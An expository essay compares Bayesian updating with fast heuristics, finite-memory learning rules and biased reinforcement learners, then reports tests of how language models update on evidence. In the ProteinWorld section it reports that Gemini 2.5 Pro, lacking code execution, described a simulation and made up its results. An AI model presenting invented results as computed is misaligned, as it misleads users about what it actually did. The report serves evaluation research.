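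Douven's results do support his view that no rule of this kind is best everywhere. When he changed the formula for how patients' risk of death rises, Popper's rule overtook the bonus rule. He sees the adjustable bonus as the main advantage of his approach, since Bayes' rule has nothing to adjust. But a Bayesian can adjust how confident she must be before she acts, and his simulation held that threshold at 0.9 for everyone while letting the bonus evolve. Adjusting the threshold also leaves her credences accurate for other uses. A doctor who has learned to over-react to evidence so that she treats patients in time will be overconfident when she tells a family how sure she is of the diagnosis.

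## Guessing which city is larger, where one clue can beat all the evidence

Douven's doctors took account of every test result, but some psychologists defend rules that ignore most of the evidence. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed a heuristic called take-the-best, which bases each decision on a single clue. They tested it on guessing which of two German cities has more people.

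### Dortmund or Düsseldorf

Gigerenzer and Goldstein collected nine yes-or-no facts about each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people. They ranked these clues by validity, which is how often a clue points to the larger city when it tells two cities apart. If only one of two cities has a soccer team in the top league, for example, it is the larger one 87% of the time. An agent using take-the-best follows these steps:

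1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses it. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. If she has heard of both, she considers the clue with the highest validity.
3. If she knows that one city has the feature, and doesn't know that the other has it too, she chooses the city that has it and stops.
4. Otherwise she goes on to the next clue, and guesses if she runs out.

The table shows the clues for Dortmund and Düsseldorf.

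| Clue | Validity | Dortmund | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Once an exposition site | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Top-league soccer team | 87% | Yes | No |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | No | Yes |
| One-letter licence plate | 75% | No | Yes |
| University | 71% | Yes | Yes |
| In the industrial belt | 56% | Yes | No |
| In former East Germany | 51% | No | No |

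She stops at the soccer team and chooses Dortmund. This is correct, since Dortmund had 599,055 people and Düsseldorf 575,794.

A Bayesian could use all nine clues. Suppose she starts at even odds and uses naive Bayes, which treats the clues as independent. A clue with validity v then multiplies the odds for the city it favours by v/(1 − v). The soccer team and the industrial belt multiply the odds for Dortmund by 6.7 × 1.3, or about 8.5. The state capital and the licence plate multiply the odds for Düsseldorf by 3.3 × 3, or about 10. She ends with a credence of 0.54 that Düsseldorf is larger, so she picks the wrong city.

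Take-the-best makes mistakes too. The soccer clue leads the agent to choose Dortmund over Essen, which had no top-league team but about 28,000 more people. To compare the methods overall, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested simulated people on every pair of cities. These people recognized anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew varying shares of the facts about them. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average. Linear regression, which adds up the clues using the weights that best fit the known populations, was right 65.7% of the time. Take-the-best looked up an average of only 5.9 of the 20 facts available for each pair, counting whether the person had heard of each city.

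The simulated people often did better if they had never heard of some of the cities. Suppose someone has heard of half the cities, knows nothing else about them, and the ones she has heard of are larger than the others 80% of the time. About half of all pairs contain exactly one city she knows. If she picks that city and guesses on the other pairs, she scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. Someone who has heard of every city and knows nothing else scores 50%. Real students show a similar effect. *Fast and Frugal Heuristics* (Bishop, 2006) reports that Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger, and 62% of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego.

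This effect gives no reason to ignore evidence. Having heard of a city is evidence that it is large, and someone who has heard of every city cannot use that clue. A Bayesian who had heard of only some of the cities would condition on which names she recognised and benefit in the same way.

### Known data and new data

Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the validities and the regression weights from the same cities they used for the test. That measures how well a method fits known data, but an agent who already knows the populations doesn't need clues. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) therefore also tested the methods on new data. They used 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, homelessness in American cities and how long different mammals sleep. They fitted the methods to one part of each data set and tested their predictions on the rest.

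Martignon and Laskey (1999) ran the same kind of test with a Bayesian network, a model that learns how the clues depend on one another and combines them using Bayes' theorem. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the 20 data sets.

| Method | Known data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75 | 71 |
| Counts the clues for each side | 73 | 69 |
| Tries clues in random order, stops at the first that differs | 69 | 65 |
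| Linear regression | 77 | 68 |
| Bayesian network | 79 | 74 |

Regression lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost only four and overtook it, even though take-the-best checked an average of only 2.4 of the 7.7 available clues. The Bayesian network did best on both tests, but its lead shrank in some cases. For homelessness, its lead over take-the-best fell from eight points on the known cities to two on the new ones.

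Bishop warns that these gaps look smaller than they are, because guessing already scores 50%. On new data, the network improves on guessing by 24 points and take-the-best by 21, so the heuristic loses about an eighth of the network's gain. That loss may be acceptable to someone in a hurry, but the heuristic still does worse than Bayesian reasoning. In these tests, using one clue beat using all the evidence only when the evidence was combined by regression or a simple count.

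Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) add in *Fast, frugal, and rational* that regression was never a standard of rationality. It assumes that clues combine linearly, which is true only in special cases and which the laws of probability don't assume.

### Why leaving out evidence can help

A method can go wrong because its assumptions are false or because it reacts to accidents in the data. Statisticians call these bias and variance. Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they scatter from one sample to the next:

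average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose two clues deserve weights of 1.2 and 0.8. One agent gives each clue a weight of 1 without looking at any data. Each weight is off by 0.2, so her squared error per weight is 0.04, all of it bias. A second agent estimates each weight from n past cases. Her estimates are right on average but have a variance of 1/n. With 10 cases, her squared error averages 0.10, so she would do better to use equal weights of 1. With 25 cases the two agents tie, and with 100 the second agent's error falls to 0.01, a quarter of the first's.

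Regression has to estimate more than take-the-best does, because the weight it gives each clue depends on how that clue overlaps with all the others, and nine clues form 36 pairs. In a small sample, many of these overlaps are due to chance. Take-the-best is less affected by them because it checks each clue separately and uses only the resulting order. However, it treats a clue that repeats an earlier one as new information.

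The advantage of take-the-best should therefore fade as data accumulate, and it does. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the data on house prices and found that take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

Chater and colleagues found a similar pattern when they returned to the German cities with four general learning methods. These included a small neural network, a decision tree and a method that finds the most similar pair it has seen and copies the answer. Take-the-best did better than all of them when they had seen few pairs, and almost as well when they had seen most or all of them. Chater and colleagues conclude that the city task is a poor way to tell good methods apart, since so many different ones score about the same. (They tested each method on every pair, including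 those it had learned from, so the results for large samples mostly measure fit.)

They also mention a test by Persson and Juslin in which ridge regression beat take-the-best even with little data. Ridge regression is ordinary regression with a penalty for large weights. The penalty has the same effect as a Bayesian prior that gives large weights low probability, which suggests that ordinary regression's problem was the lack of a prior.

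### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues turned this suggestion into a theorem. They first considered an agent who knows which way each clue points but not how much it matters. Her prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, highest at zero, with a width of η. When η is very large, the data almost entirely determine the weights, much as in ordinary regression. As η shrinks towards zero, the weights become tiny, but the ratios between them approach 1. Only the ratios affect which city she chooses, so in the limit she counts the clues for each side, and her prior is so strong that no amount of data can change this.

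They tried many prior widths between these extremes on the same 20 data sets, and an intermediate width predicted best on every one, whatever the size of the training sample. Regression also did better than counting when it was given the direction of each clue. In the earlier contests, it had to estimate from a small sample whether each clue counted for or against, and it sometimes got this wrong.

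Take-the-best needed another model, in which the agent predicts the answer once for each clue, and each prediction can draw on all the clues. Her prior pulls the influence of the other clues towards zero. With a weak prior, every prediction is the same as in ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong prior, each prediction relies only on its own clue, with a weight that reflects that clue's validity. If she then acts on the strongest prediction and ignores the rest, she chooses exactly as take-the-best does. Again, a prior of intermediate strength did best on all 20 data sets.

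The derivation is less convincing for take-the-best than for counting. Parpart and colleagues add the instruction to act on the strongest prediction to the model, rather than deriving it from the prior or Bayes' rule, and that instruction accounts for most of what is distinctive about the heuristic. But the comparison across priors shows that take-the-best discards information about how clues overlap that the agent could have used.

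The two weights of 1.2 and 0.8 show why the middle does best. Suppose a Bayesian expects weights to be near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Her estimate falls between 1 and the value estimated from the data, and it moves towards the data as cases accumulate. The table gives the average squared error for each weight.

| Past cases | Assumes both weights are 1 | Estimates from data alone | Combines the two |
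|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) claims that in some situations a mind would gain nothing from a more complex strategy, even if using it took no effort. This is true if the only alternative is regression without a prior, but not if the alternatives include a suitable prior, which lets the agent use the extra information without trusting it too much. An agent who uses ordinary regression behaves as if enormous weights were as plausible as modest ones. Her prior doesn't fit the environment, so Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that more evidence will actually help her.

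But the Bayesian's advantage depends on her prior being roughly right. If she were too sure that the weights were near 1, with a prior standard deviation of 0.05, her error after 100 cases would be 0.026, which is worse than if she had relied on the data alone. Parpart and colleagues identified the best prior strength for each data set from its test results, which an agent making real predictions would not have.

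Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, reduce this risk by basing the prior on the heuristic. Ridge regression pulls every weight towards zero, as if no clue meant anything. Their models instead pull the weights towards those of a heuristic fitted to the training data. On the 20 data sets, with 50 training pairs each, too strong a prior reduced ridge regression's accuracy towards chance, but reduced the new models' accuracy only to that of the heuristic. The benefit came from what the heuristics get right about the clues, because an overly strong prior did serious harm when it pulled the weights towards a shuffled set of regression weights.

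### Splitting money equally

Investors face a similar choice. Under standard portfolio theory, they look for the best balance of return and risk, which requires estimating each asset's average return, its variance, and its covariance with every other asset. With 25 assets, that takes 350 estimates. A much simpler rule is to put the same amount into each asset.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*) compared the equal split with 14 models on seven sets of financial data. No model consistently earned a better return for its risk than the equal split on new data. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

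This case is harder for defenders of conditioning than the German cities, because some of the 14 models were Bayesian. They can still reply that those models had the wrong priors. An investor could start from the belief that the equal split is nearly right and update from there. As in the table of weights, this would do better than always keeping the equal split if she chose the strength of that belief well. But if it takes centuries of data to improve on the equal split, choosing well would gain her little, and choosing badly could leave her worse off.

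### Fitting the rule to the environment

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the structure of its environment. In some environments, take-the-best loses no accuracy by stopping at the first clue that differs. If four independent clues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, the later clues together can never outweigh an earlier one, so adding up all the evidence always gives the same answer. Estimating the weights could only introduce mistakes. The German cities lack this structure, as the example of Düsseldorf's two clues against Dortmund's soccer team showed, and the heuristic's success there depends more on having few data to learn from.

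Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a medical example, a method by the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk. It uses at most three yes-or-no questions, taken in order, and was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables.

*Cognitive success*, a paper on how to justify systems of reasoning, connects ecological rationality with an old problem about induction, which is that no method of predicting the future from the past is best in every possible world. Guarantees of success either need restrictive conditions or apply only in the infinitely long run. This is true of conditioning too. Its success in a given environment depends on the prior, so a defender of heuristics can fairly ask where the Bayesian's prior came from.

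The same question applies to the heuristic. Bishop doubts that people are good at recognising where each heuristic works. In a test he discusses, investors would have beaten the market over six months by buying shares in companies they had heard of, but nobody knows whether the rule suited the market or was lucky. An agent who has good reason to think take-the-best suits her problem knows something about how its clues behave, and a Bayesian could put that knowledge into a prior.

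Chater and colleagues make a related point using a bird's wing. The wing has nearly the shape an engineer would calculate, and the calculation explains why it works, although birds don't calculate it. Similarly, someone can use take-the-best successfully without knowing any probability theory, while a Bayesian analysis explains why one clue was enough. She may have copied the rule from others or kept it because it worked. The rule saves her the work of finding a prior and calculating with it, so her best argument against conditioning is that it doesn't meet the condition of being free and feasible.

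## A learner with a few memory states, where exact updating is out of reach

Take-the-best saves work, but most people could condition on nine clues if they had to. Other agents can't, because they can't store the evidence or finish the calculation. Mathematicians know exactly how well any rule can do when an agent has only a few memory states. An agent who follows a nearly optimal rule ignores almost all opposing evidence once she has formed an opinion.

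### Two memory states

Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two kinds of coin are equally likely. An agent watches a long series of tosses and must say which kind it is whenever someone asks. Between tosses she remembers only which of a few memory states she is in, so she can't keep a full count of heads and tails. Her rule specifies which state she moves to after each toss, possibly at random, and which coin she names in each state. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) found the lowest long-run error for two-hypothesis problems like this one.

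A Bayesian would remember how many more heads than tails she has seen, which can be any whole number. An agent with two memory states can do no better than remember the last toss. She guesses the heads-favouring coin after a head and the other coin after a tail, and she is wrong one-third of the time, however many tosses she sees.

To see why no two-state rule beats this, call her states Up, where she names the heads-favouring coin, and Down. In the long run she moves up as often as she moves down, so

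time in Up / time in Down = chance of moving up from Down / chance of moving down from Up

A head is twice as likely with the heads-favouring coin as with the other, and a tail is half as likely. Swapping the coins can therefore change each chance on the right-hand side by a factor of at most 2, and the ratio of times by a factor of at most 4. Remembering the last toss reaches the full factor of 4, because it makes her right with odds of 2 to 1 for either coin. Any rule with better odds for one coin has worse odds for the other, and a higher average error.

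Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, give the general formula for equally probable hypotheses:

lowest error = 1 / (γ^((S − 1)/2) + 1)

S is the number of states, and γ is the largest likelihood ratio that one observation can have, divided by the smallest. Here a head has a ratio of 2 and a tail 1/2, so γ is 4. The lowest error is 1/3 with two states, 1/5 with three, 1/9 with four and 1/513 with ten, so a small memory is enough when each toss is this informative. If the coin's chance of heads were either 51% or 49%, an agent with ten states would still be wrong 41% of the time. For the original coin, a Bayesian who can count needs only seven tosses to get her error below the three-state limit, to 17%.

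Hellman and Cover's version of the formula also applies to unequal priors. If the agent starts with a credence above 0.8 in one kind of coin, a two-state memory doesn't help her, because she does as well by always guessing that kind as by watching the tosses.

### Why she stops listening

With three states, the agent can move up one state after a head and down one after a tail. In the middle state she has to guess. If she sees a tail in the top state, she moves down only with probability δ, and likewise for moving up after a head in the bottom state. The table shows the long-run results.

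| δ | Time in the middle state | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 20.1% |
| 0 | 0% after the first toss | 33.3% |

With a small δ, she spends little time in the middle state, where she knows least. But if she never left the extreme states, the first toss would decide her opinion for good. Leaving them occasionally corrects her mistakes, because opposing tosses are twice as common when she is wrong. If the coin favours heads, she is twice as likely on any toss to leave the bottom state when she is in it as to leave the top state when she is in that one. From the middle, she is twice as likely to go up as down. Together, these two effects give her odds of 4 to 1 of being right.

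A small δ makes the agent slow to correct a mistake. With δ at 0.01, an agent at the wrong end takes about 225 tosses on average to reach the right one. Reducing δ further always lowers the long-run error slightly, but at δ = 0 the error jumps to 1/3. So there is no best rule, because the error can get as close to 1/5 as we like but never reach it.

Randomness can also make a rule more accurate. In *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, Hellman and Cover (1971) proved that for any number of memory states, there are problems in which every rule without randomness does barely better than guessing, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right. This advantage depends on the coin's bias staying the same. Monte and Said (2010) showed that when an agent's signals come from a hidden state that can change over time, the best symmetric rule may need no randomness.

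The limit also depends on her not knowing how many tosses she has seen. Berg and colleagues describe how an outside clock would remove the limit. She looks alternately for runs of heads and runs of tails, and always names the coin favoured by the last run she found. The clock determines how long the next run must be. Suppose the heads-favouring coin has a probability of about 1/i of producing the i-th run of heads she looks for. The other coin's probability is then about 1/i^2.7. Over all the runs she looks for, the first probabilities add up to infinity and the second to a finite number, so a heads-favouring coin will produce the required run of heads infinitely often, and the other coin only finitely often. With matching run lengths for tails, she eventually stops making mistakes, and a version of this method needs only three states. Berg and colleagues exclude such rules because a clock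 that runs for ever needs unlimited memory.

*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) extends the original result to hypotheses that each allow a set of distributions, such as "heads more than 60% of the time". With one extra memory state, its rule guarantees a worst-case error no higher than that of any rule without the extra state.

### First impressions and polarised opinions

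Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, argues that several familiar biases follow from this kind of memory. In Wilson's 2003 working paper of the same title, there is a small, constant chance after each signal that the evidence will end and the agent will have to choose. A best rule exists however small that chance is. As the chance approaches zero, the probability that she leaves an extreme state also approaches zero, but more slowly, so she will almost certainly have left it many times before she has to choose.

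Suppose an agent with three memory states sees a head and then two tails. The head moves her to the top state, and she will probably still be there after the tails, with a credence of 0.8 that the coin favours heads. If the two tails had come first, she would have ended with a credence of 0.2. A Bayesian would have a credence of 1/3 in either case. Over a very long series the order effect reverses, and later flips matter more than early ones, because she will have forgotten where she started but a run of heads at the end can still move her up.

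Two agents can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Wilson's example is based on a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and both became more convinced of their own views. In the example, two agents have five memory states each, and each study points the right way two-thirds of the time. In the long run, the five states correspond to credences of 0.06, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94 that capital punishment deters crime. The opponent starts at 0.2 and the supporter at 0.8, and they read one study against deterrence, then two for it, then another against. The first study takes the opponent down to 0.06, where she will probably ignore the rest. It takes the supporter down to 0.5, but the next two take him up to 0.94, where he will probably ignore the last one. Bayesians would have finished where they started, because the studies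 cancel out.

Each step between states changes the odds by a factor of 4, although one study justifies a factor of only 2. The agent therefore overreacts to short series of evidence. After a long one-sided series she is underconfident, because her memory can't represent a credence above 0.94. When signals vary in strength and she expects a long wait, her best rule is to ignore all but the strongest signal on each side.

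In an older model from *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1997) assume that the agent has a confirmatory bias. If the bias is strong enough, she may become nearly certain of a falsehood even with infinite evidence. Wilson's agent becomes that confident only if her memory is large, and the probability that she is right rises with the number of states. The best rule produces these patterns, but this does not establish that a small memory causes them in people, because someone with a careless habit of defending her first opinion would behave in much the same way.

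### Choosing with an unsteady hand

Confirmation bias can also help an agent who remembers enough but doesn't always choose the option she thinks is better. In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated agents who repeatedly choose between two options. Each option pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise 0, and the agent sees both results, including the one she passed up. She updates her estimate V of each option by

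new V = old V + learning rate × (payoff − old V)

The learning rate is higher for confirming results, which are good surprises about the option she chose and bad surprises about the other. The gap between her estimates and a noise level β then determine how often she picks the option she values more:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/β))

Lefebvre and colleagues tried 19 values for each of the two learning rates with 45 pairs of payoff probabilities. They compared the best biased agent with one that uses the plain average of all past payoffs, which is close to a Bayesian estimate. Without noise, the averaging agent earned about 0.2% more over 1,024 choices. With noise (β) at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the biased agent earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more.

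The bias helps by exaggerating the difference between the options. Suppose they pay with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35. If the agent usually picks the better one, its estimate settles where upward and downward changes balance, and this gives a simple result:

odds of the estimate = b × odds of the true probability

Here b is the confirming rate divided by the disconfirming rate. For the option she usually passes up, b divides the odds instead. With rates of 0.35 and 0.15, her estimates settle near 0.8 and 0.2. At a noise level of 0.3, she would choose the better option 73% of the time with accurate estimates and 88% of the time with these exaggerated ones.

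The same mechanism can keep her on the worse option. If she starts out preferring it, the bias inflates her estimate of it and lowers her estimate of the better one. When she always picks the option she values more, the false belief persists if b² exceeds the ratio of the two options' true odds, which in this example means b above 1.86. Random choices raise the threshold, but with rates of 0.45 and 0.05, so that b is 9, many simulated agents settled on the worse option and average earnings fell.

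### When the bias earns less

The type of feedback also matters. If the agent sees only the result of the option she chose, she can't correct both estimates at once, and the best bias depends on how rewarding the options are. Suppose she learns more from good surprises than bad ones, with b = 7/3, and tries both options often enough for the estimates to settle.

| True probabilities | Estimates | True gap | Estimated gap |
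|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.50 and 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.95 and 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Her optimism widens the gap between her two estimates when payoffs are low, but when payoffs are high both estimates move close to 1 and the options become harder to tell apart, so she would do better to learn more from bad surprises. People do not seem to switch biases in this way. Lefebvre and colleagues cite experiments in which participants' learning rates were similar for high and low payoffs, and suggest that either people fail to maximise reward or the theory for this kind of feedback needs revision.

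Biased learning has mixed results in changing environments. In Lefebvre and colleagues' simulations, biased agents with noisy choices still earned more after the two options' payoffs swapped or drifted. When choices were accurate, no level of bias significantly raised earnings, and a bias as strong as that estimated in people (b of about 3) reduced them. Simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* found that learning quickly from bad surprises is especially valuable in a changing environment, because a run of them is often the first sign that the better option has changed. But *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* reports that learning more from good outcomes improved choices in a task where the better option changed, particularly when the options paid only 40% and 10% of the time.

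Even where the bias earns more, it leaves the agent with false beliefs. She would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the better option pays out, although the ticket is worth 65 cents. An agent who could double the gap between accurate estimates just before choosing would get the same protection from noise without this mistake. Lefebvre and colleagues rule this out by fixing the noise level, and they acknowledge that an unbiased agent with less noise could do as well as a biased one with more. They also expect no similar benefit from the bias if the noise affects the agent's learning instead of her choices.

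Some apparent confirmation bias may be ordinary Bayesian updating. *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* proposes a Bayesian model for ambiguous feedback. An agent who expects a good result should be more inclined to interpret an unclear result as good, as with the coin in dim light.

### The price of an exact answer

An agent who remembers everything and makes no errors may still be unable to compute her posterior. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every network would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems, and for many of these, decades of research have not produced one.

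The proof uses a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Cooper turns any such problem into a network. Each variable becomes a fair coin toss, each condition becomes a node that is true if the tosses satisfy it, and a final node is true if all the conditions are. The probability that the final node is true equals the share of assignments that satisfy every condition, so it is above zero exactly when the problem has a solution. Anyone who could always calculate that probability quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

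This result concerns the worst case, and exact inference is easy in many networks, such as those without loops. Some later papers tried to identify more precisely which networks are hard, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time (the Exponential Time Hypothesis). In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hardness results that assumed the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, but Cooper's theorem never depended on it. A method that beats exponential time can still be far too slow to use, and nobody has settled whether a fast one exists.

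One alternative is to draw a few samples from the posterior and choose the option that most of them favor. *One and Done?* (Vul et al., 2014) argues that an agent whose time is valuable should often draw only one sample. Suppose she has two options, and one has a 0.8 posterior probability of being right. Each sample takes one second, and an exact calculation takes 30.

| Method | Right | Right answers per hour, if each decision takes 10 more seconds | If it takes 60 more seconds |
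|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 68% | 223 | 40 |
| Three samples | 74% | 204 | 42 |
| Five samples | 77% | 184 | 42 |
| Exact calculation | 80% | 72 | 32 |

One sample is best when decisions are quick, and a few are best when each decision takes longer even without the sampling. The example counts only right answers, and an agent who could lose her savings on a wrong answer should calculate for longer. It also assumes that she can draw samples from the posterior with little computation. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximate inference is NP-hard in general, so sampling won't solve her problem in every network.

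Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths generalise this approach and call it resource rationality. An agent is resource-rational if, out of the methods her brain can run, she uses the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting what she loses by computing. They apply this to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to an initial number. Suppose an agent's first guess is 16 units too low, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and she loses $1 per unit of error and $1.50 per adjustment. The first three adjustments reduce her loss from error by $8, $4 and $2. A fourth would reduce it by only $1, so she should stop while her estimate is still 2 units too low. This explains the bias only if someone can measure the loss per adjustment independently, because a theorist who was free to choose it could make almost any stopping point look rational.

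### A Bayesian who designs the learner

A defender of conditioning can say that a Bayesian would choose these rules if she had to design a learner with limited abilities. She would use her prior over coins or tasks to calculate the expected utility of each feasible rule, then pick the rule with the highest.

The reply is strongest when the limit is on memory. Wilson describes the agent as Bayesian. In each memory state, the agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability that it is true given that she is in that state, so she has conditioned on everything she still knows. Wilson also proves that if the chance of having to choose is the same after every signal, the agent has no reason at any single step to depart from the rule that was best in advance. The absent-minded driver, by contrast, wants to abandon his plan when he reconsiders at an exit. Wilson's result can fail when there is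 a known deadline, because the agent may be able to infer how much time is left.

But the designer's calculation shows that the learner should ignore most of the tosses that contradict her, so conditioning on each toss is not her best policy. The designer still chooses a rule by its expected utility, but the result doesn't depend on that principle, since a designer who cared only about the worst case would reach the same limit of 1/5.

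For the noisy chooser, the reply needs a prior over tasks, because the best learning rates depend on the noise, the payoffs and how often they change, and the agent rarely knows these at the start. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that evolution may have set a default that suited ancestors who had to decide quickly, and that this default may serve people badly when they have time to think. A Bayesian designer with the right prior over ancestral tasks might have picked the same default. But a designer could justify any rule that does best on average in some environment by choosing a suitable prior, so the reply supports this bias no more than it would support the opposite bias in a different environment.

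The designer also has to compare every feasible rule across every possible task, which is usually harder than the inference the learner was trying to avoid. If evolution or an engineer did that work beforehand, the learner can just follow the resulting rule. A learner who must choose her own rule needs a method of choosing that takes little computation, and justifying that method on Bayesian grounds would require another calculation that is too hard for her.

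## Language models given evidence step by step

Developers train a language model to predict text, and then usually to follow instructions, without choosing a rule for how it updates on evidence. They find out afterwards how it does so. People now give such models case histories, experimental results and news reports piece by piece and ask how probable something is, so researchers have measured how closely the answers follow Bayes' rule.

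Some tests supply the prior and the likelihoods, usually by inventing a problem and stating its probabilities in the prompt. Bayesian updating is then the best policy by construction, as long as the test draws its cases from the same prior. Other tests ask the model for its own prior, likelihoods and posterior, and check whether the posterior follows from the other two by Bayes' rule. A model can pass this kind of test even if its likelihoods are badly wrong. It can also fail when the posterior it states is more accurate than the calculated one.

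### Identifying an invented protein

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests language models on ProteinWorld, a set of five invented worlds. In each world, a protein belongs to one of eight classes, and the model has to work out which one from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of the protein's hidden attributes in each class, and how each experiment's result depends on those attributes. A separate program calculates the correct posterior from the same numbers. Because the names and numbers are new, the answers can't have been in the model's training data.

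In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute, which has a normal distribution within each class. One of the published examples has four equally probable classes and a reading of −1.47. Readings average −0.78 with a variance of 0.43 for the class Xylocorein, and 0.94 with a variance of 0.81 for Nebulase. The density at −1.47 is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two classes. The likelihood ratio of Xylocorein to Nebulase is therefore 29, and the posterior probability is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase.

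Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave the two classes probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer immediately. It ranked the classes correctly but updated as if the likelihood ratio were less than 2. When it could write out its reasoning first, it calculated each density and gave the correct posterior to three decimal places.

Filbry and colleagues measure such errors by the KL divergence from the correct posterior to the model's, which is 0.32 nats for Gemma's immediate answer. They chose this direction because it heavily penalises a model for ruling out a class that is still possible. (They replace a credence of zero with one in a million, so the penalty stays finite.)

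None of the five open models in the study updated accurately without reasoning. With reasoning on, the three that had a reasoning mode came close to zero divergence on the simple version, regardless of how many experiments they had seen. Their remaining errors came from arithmetic slips or from running out of space before they had finished. They also wrote thousands of words rechecking answers that were already right.

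In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another through squares and other nonlinear functions, and the experiments are noisy. The likelihoods have no exact formula, so even the reference program estimates them by simulation. The table shows the credences that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in one example after two experiments.

| Class | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
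|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 1.07 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

Gemini set up the problem correctly each time and identified the need for a simulation. When it could not run code, it described a simulation anyway and made up the results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it used average values for the attributes and gave two of the classes zero probability. This time it identified the correct class as most probable, but the two zeros made its divergence far worse, and conditioning on later evidence could not correct them. When it could run code, it wrote a program that drew a million samples for each class, and its answer differed from the reference by about the amount expected from sampling error.

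### Choosing the next experiment

A wrong posterior can also lead to a bad choice of evidence. In Filbry and colleagues' test, the agent runs whichever experiment has the highest expected information gain. This is the average reduction in the entropy of the agent's credences, meaning the log loss it expects from them. Suppose an experiment could settle whether the protein in the table is Somatoplexin. Its expected gain is 0.57 of the 1.34 nats of entropy under the reference posterior, but zero under the posterior that gives Somatoplexin zero probability, so an agent with that second posterior would never choose the experiment.

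To include this effect, Filbry and colleagues let a Bayesian reference agent choose its own experiments and compared each agent's final credence in the true class. Without reasoning, every model finished at least 30 percentage points below the reference agent. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the reference agent throughout the simple version. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well short of it with reasoning alone but matched it with code.

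These models, like those in the other experiments in this section, are older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026. Filbry and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 to edit their paper but did not test them, and some of the other experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may not fail in the same ways, and where Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, newer models with the same tools can probably do at least as well.

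### Twenty questions

In Filbry and colleagues' other task, the model has to identify one of 40 animals, such as a sea otter or a brown bear, with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. It isn't told which 40 they are, but it keeps a list of candidates and estimates how well each one fits all the answers so far. These estimates, scaled to sum to 1, are its posterior. To get the reference posterior, the researchers ask the model about each question separately and multiply the numbers it gives.

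Suppose two candidates remain, an otter and a bear. When the model rates each answer separately, it gives "lives near water" a probability of 1 for the otter and 0.5 for the bear, and "eats mostly fish" 0.8 and 0.4. The products are 0.8 and 0.2, so the reference credence in the otter is 0.8. If the model rates both answers together and gives the otter 0.9 and the bear 0.6, its own credence in the otter is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6.

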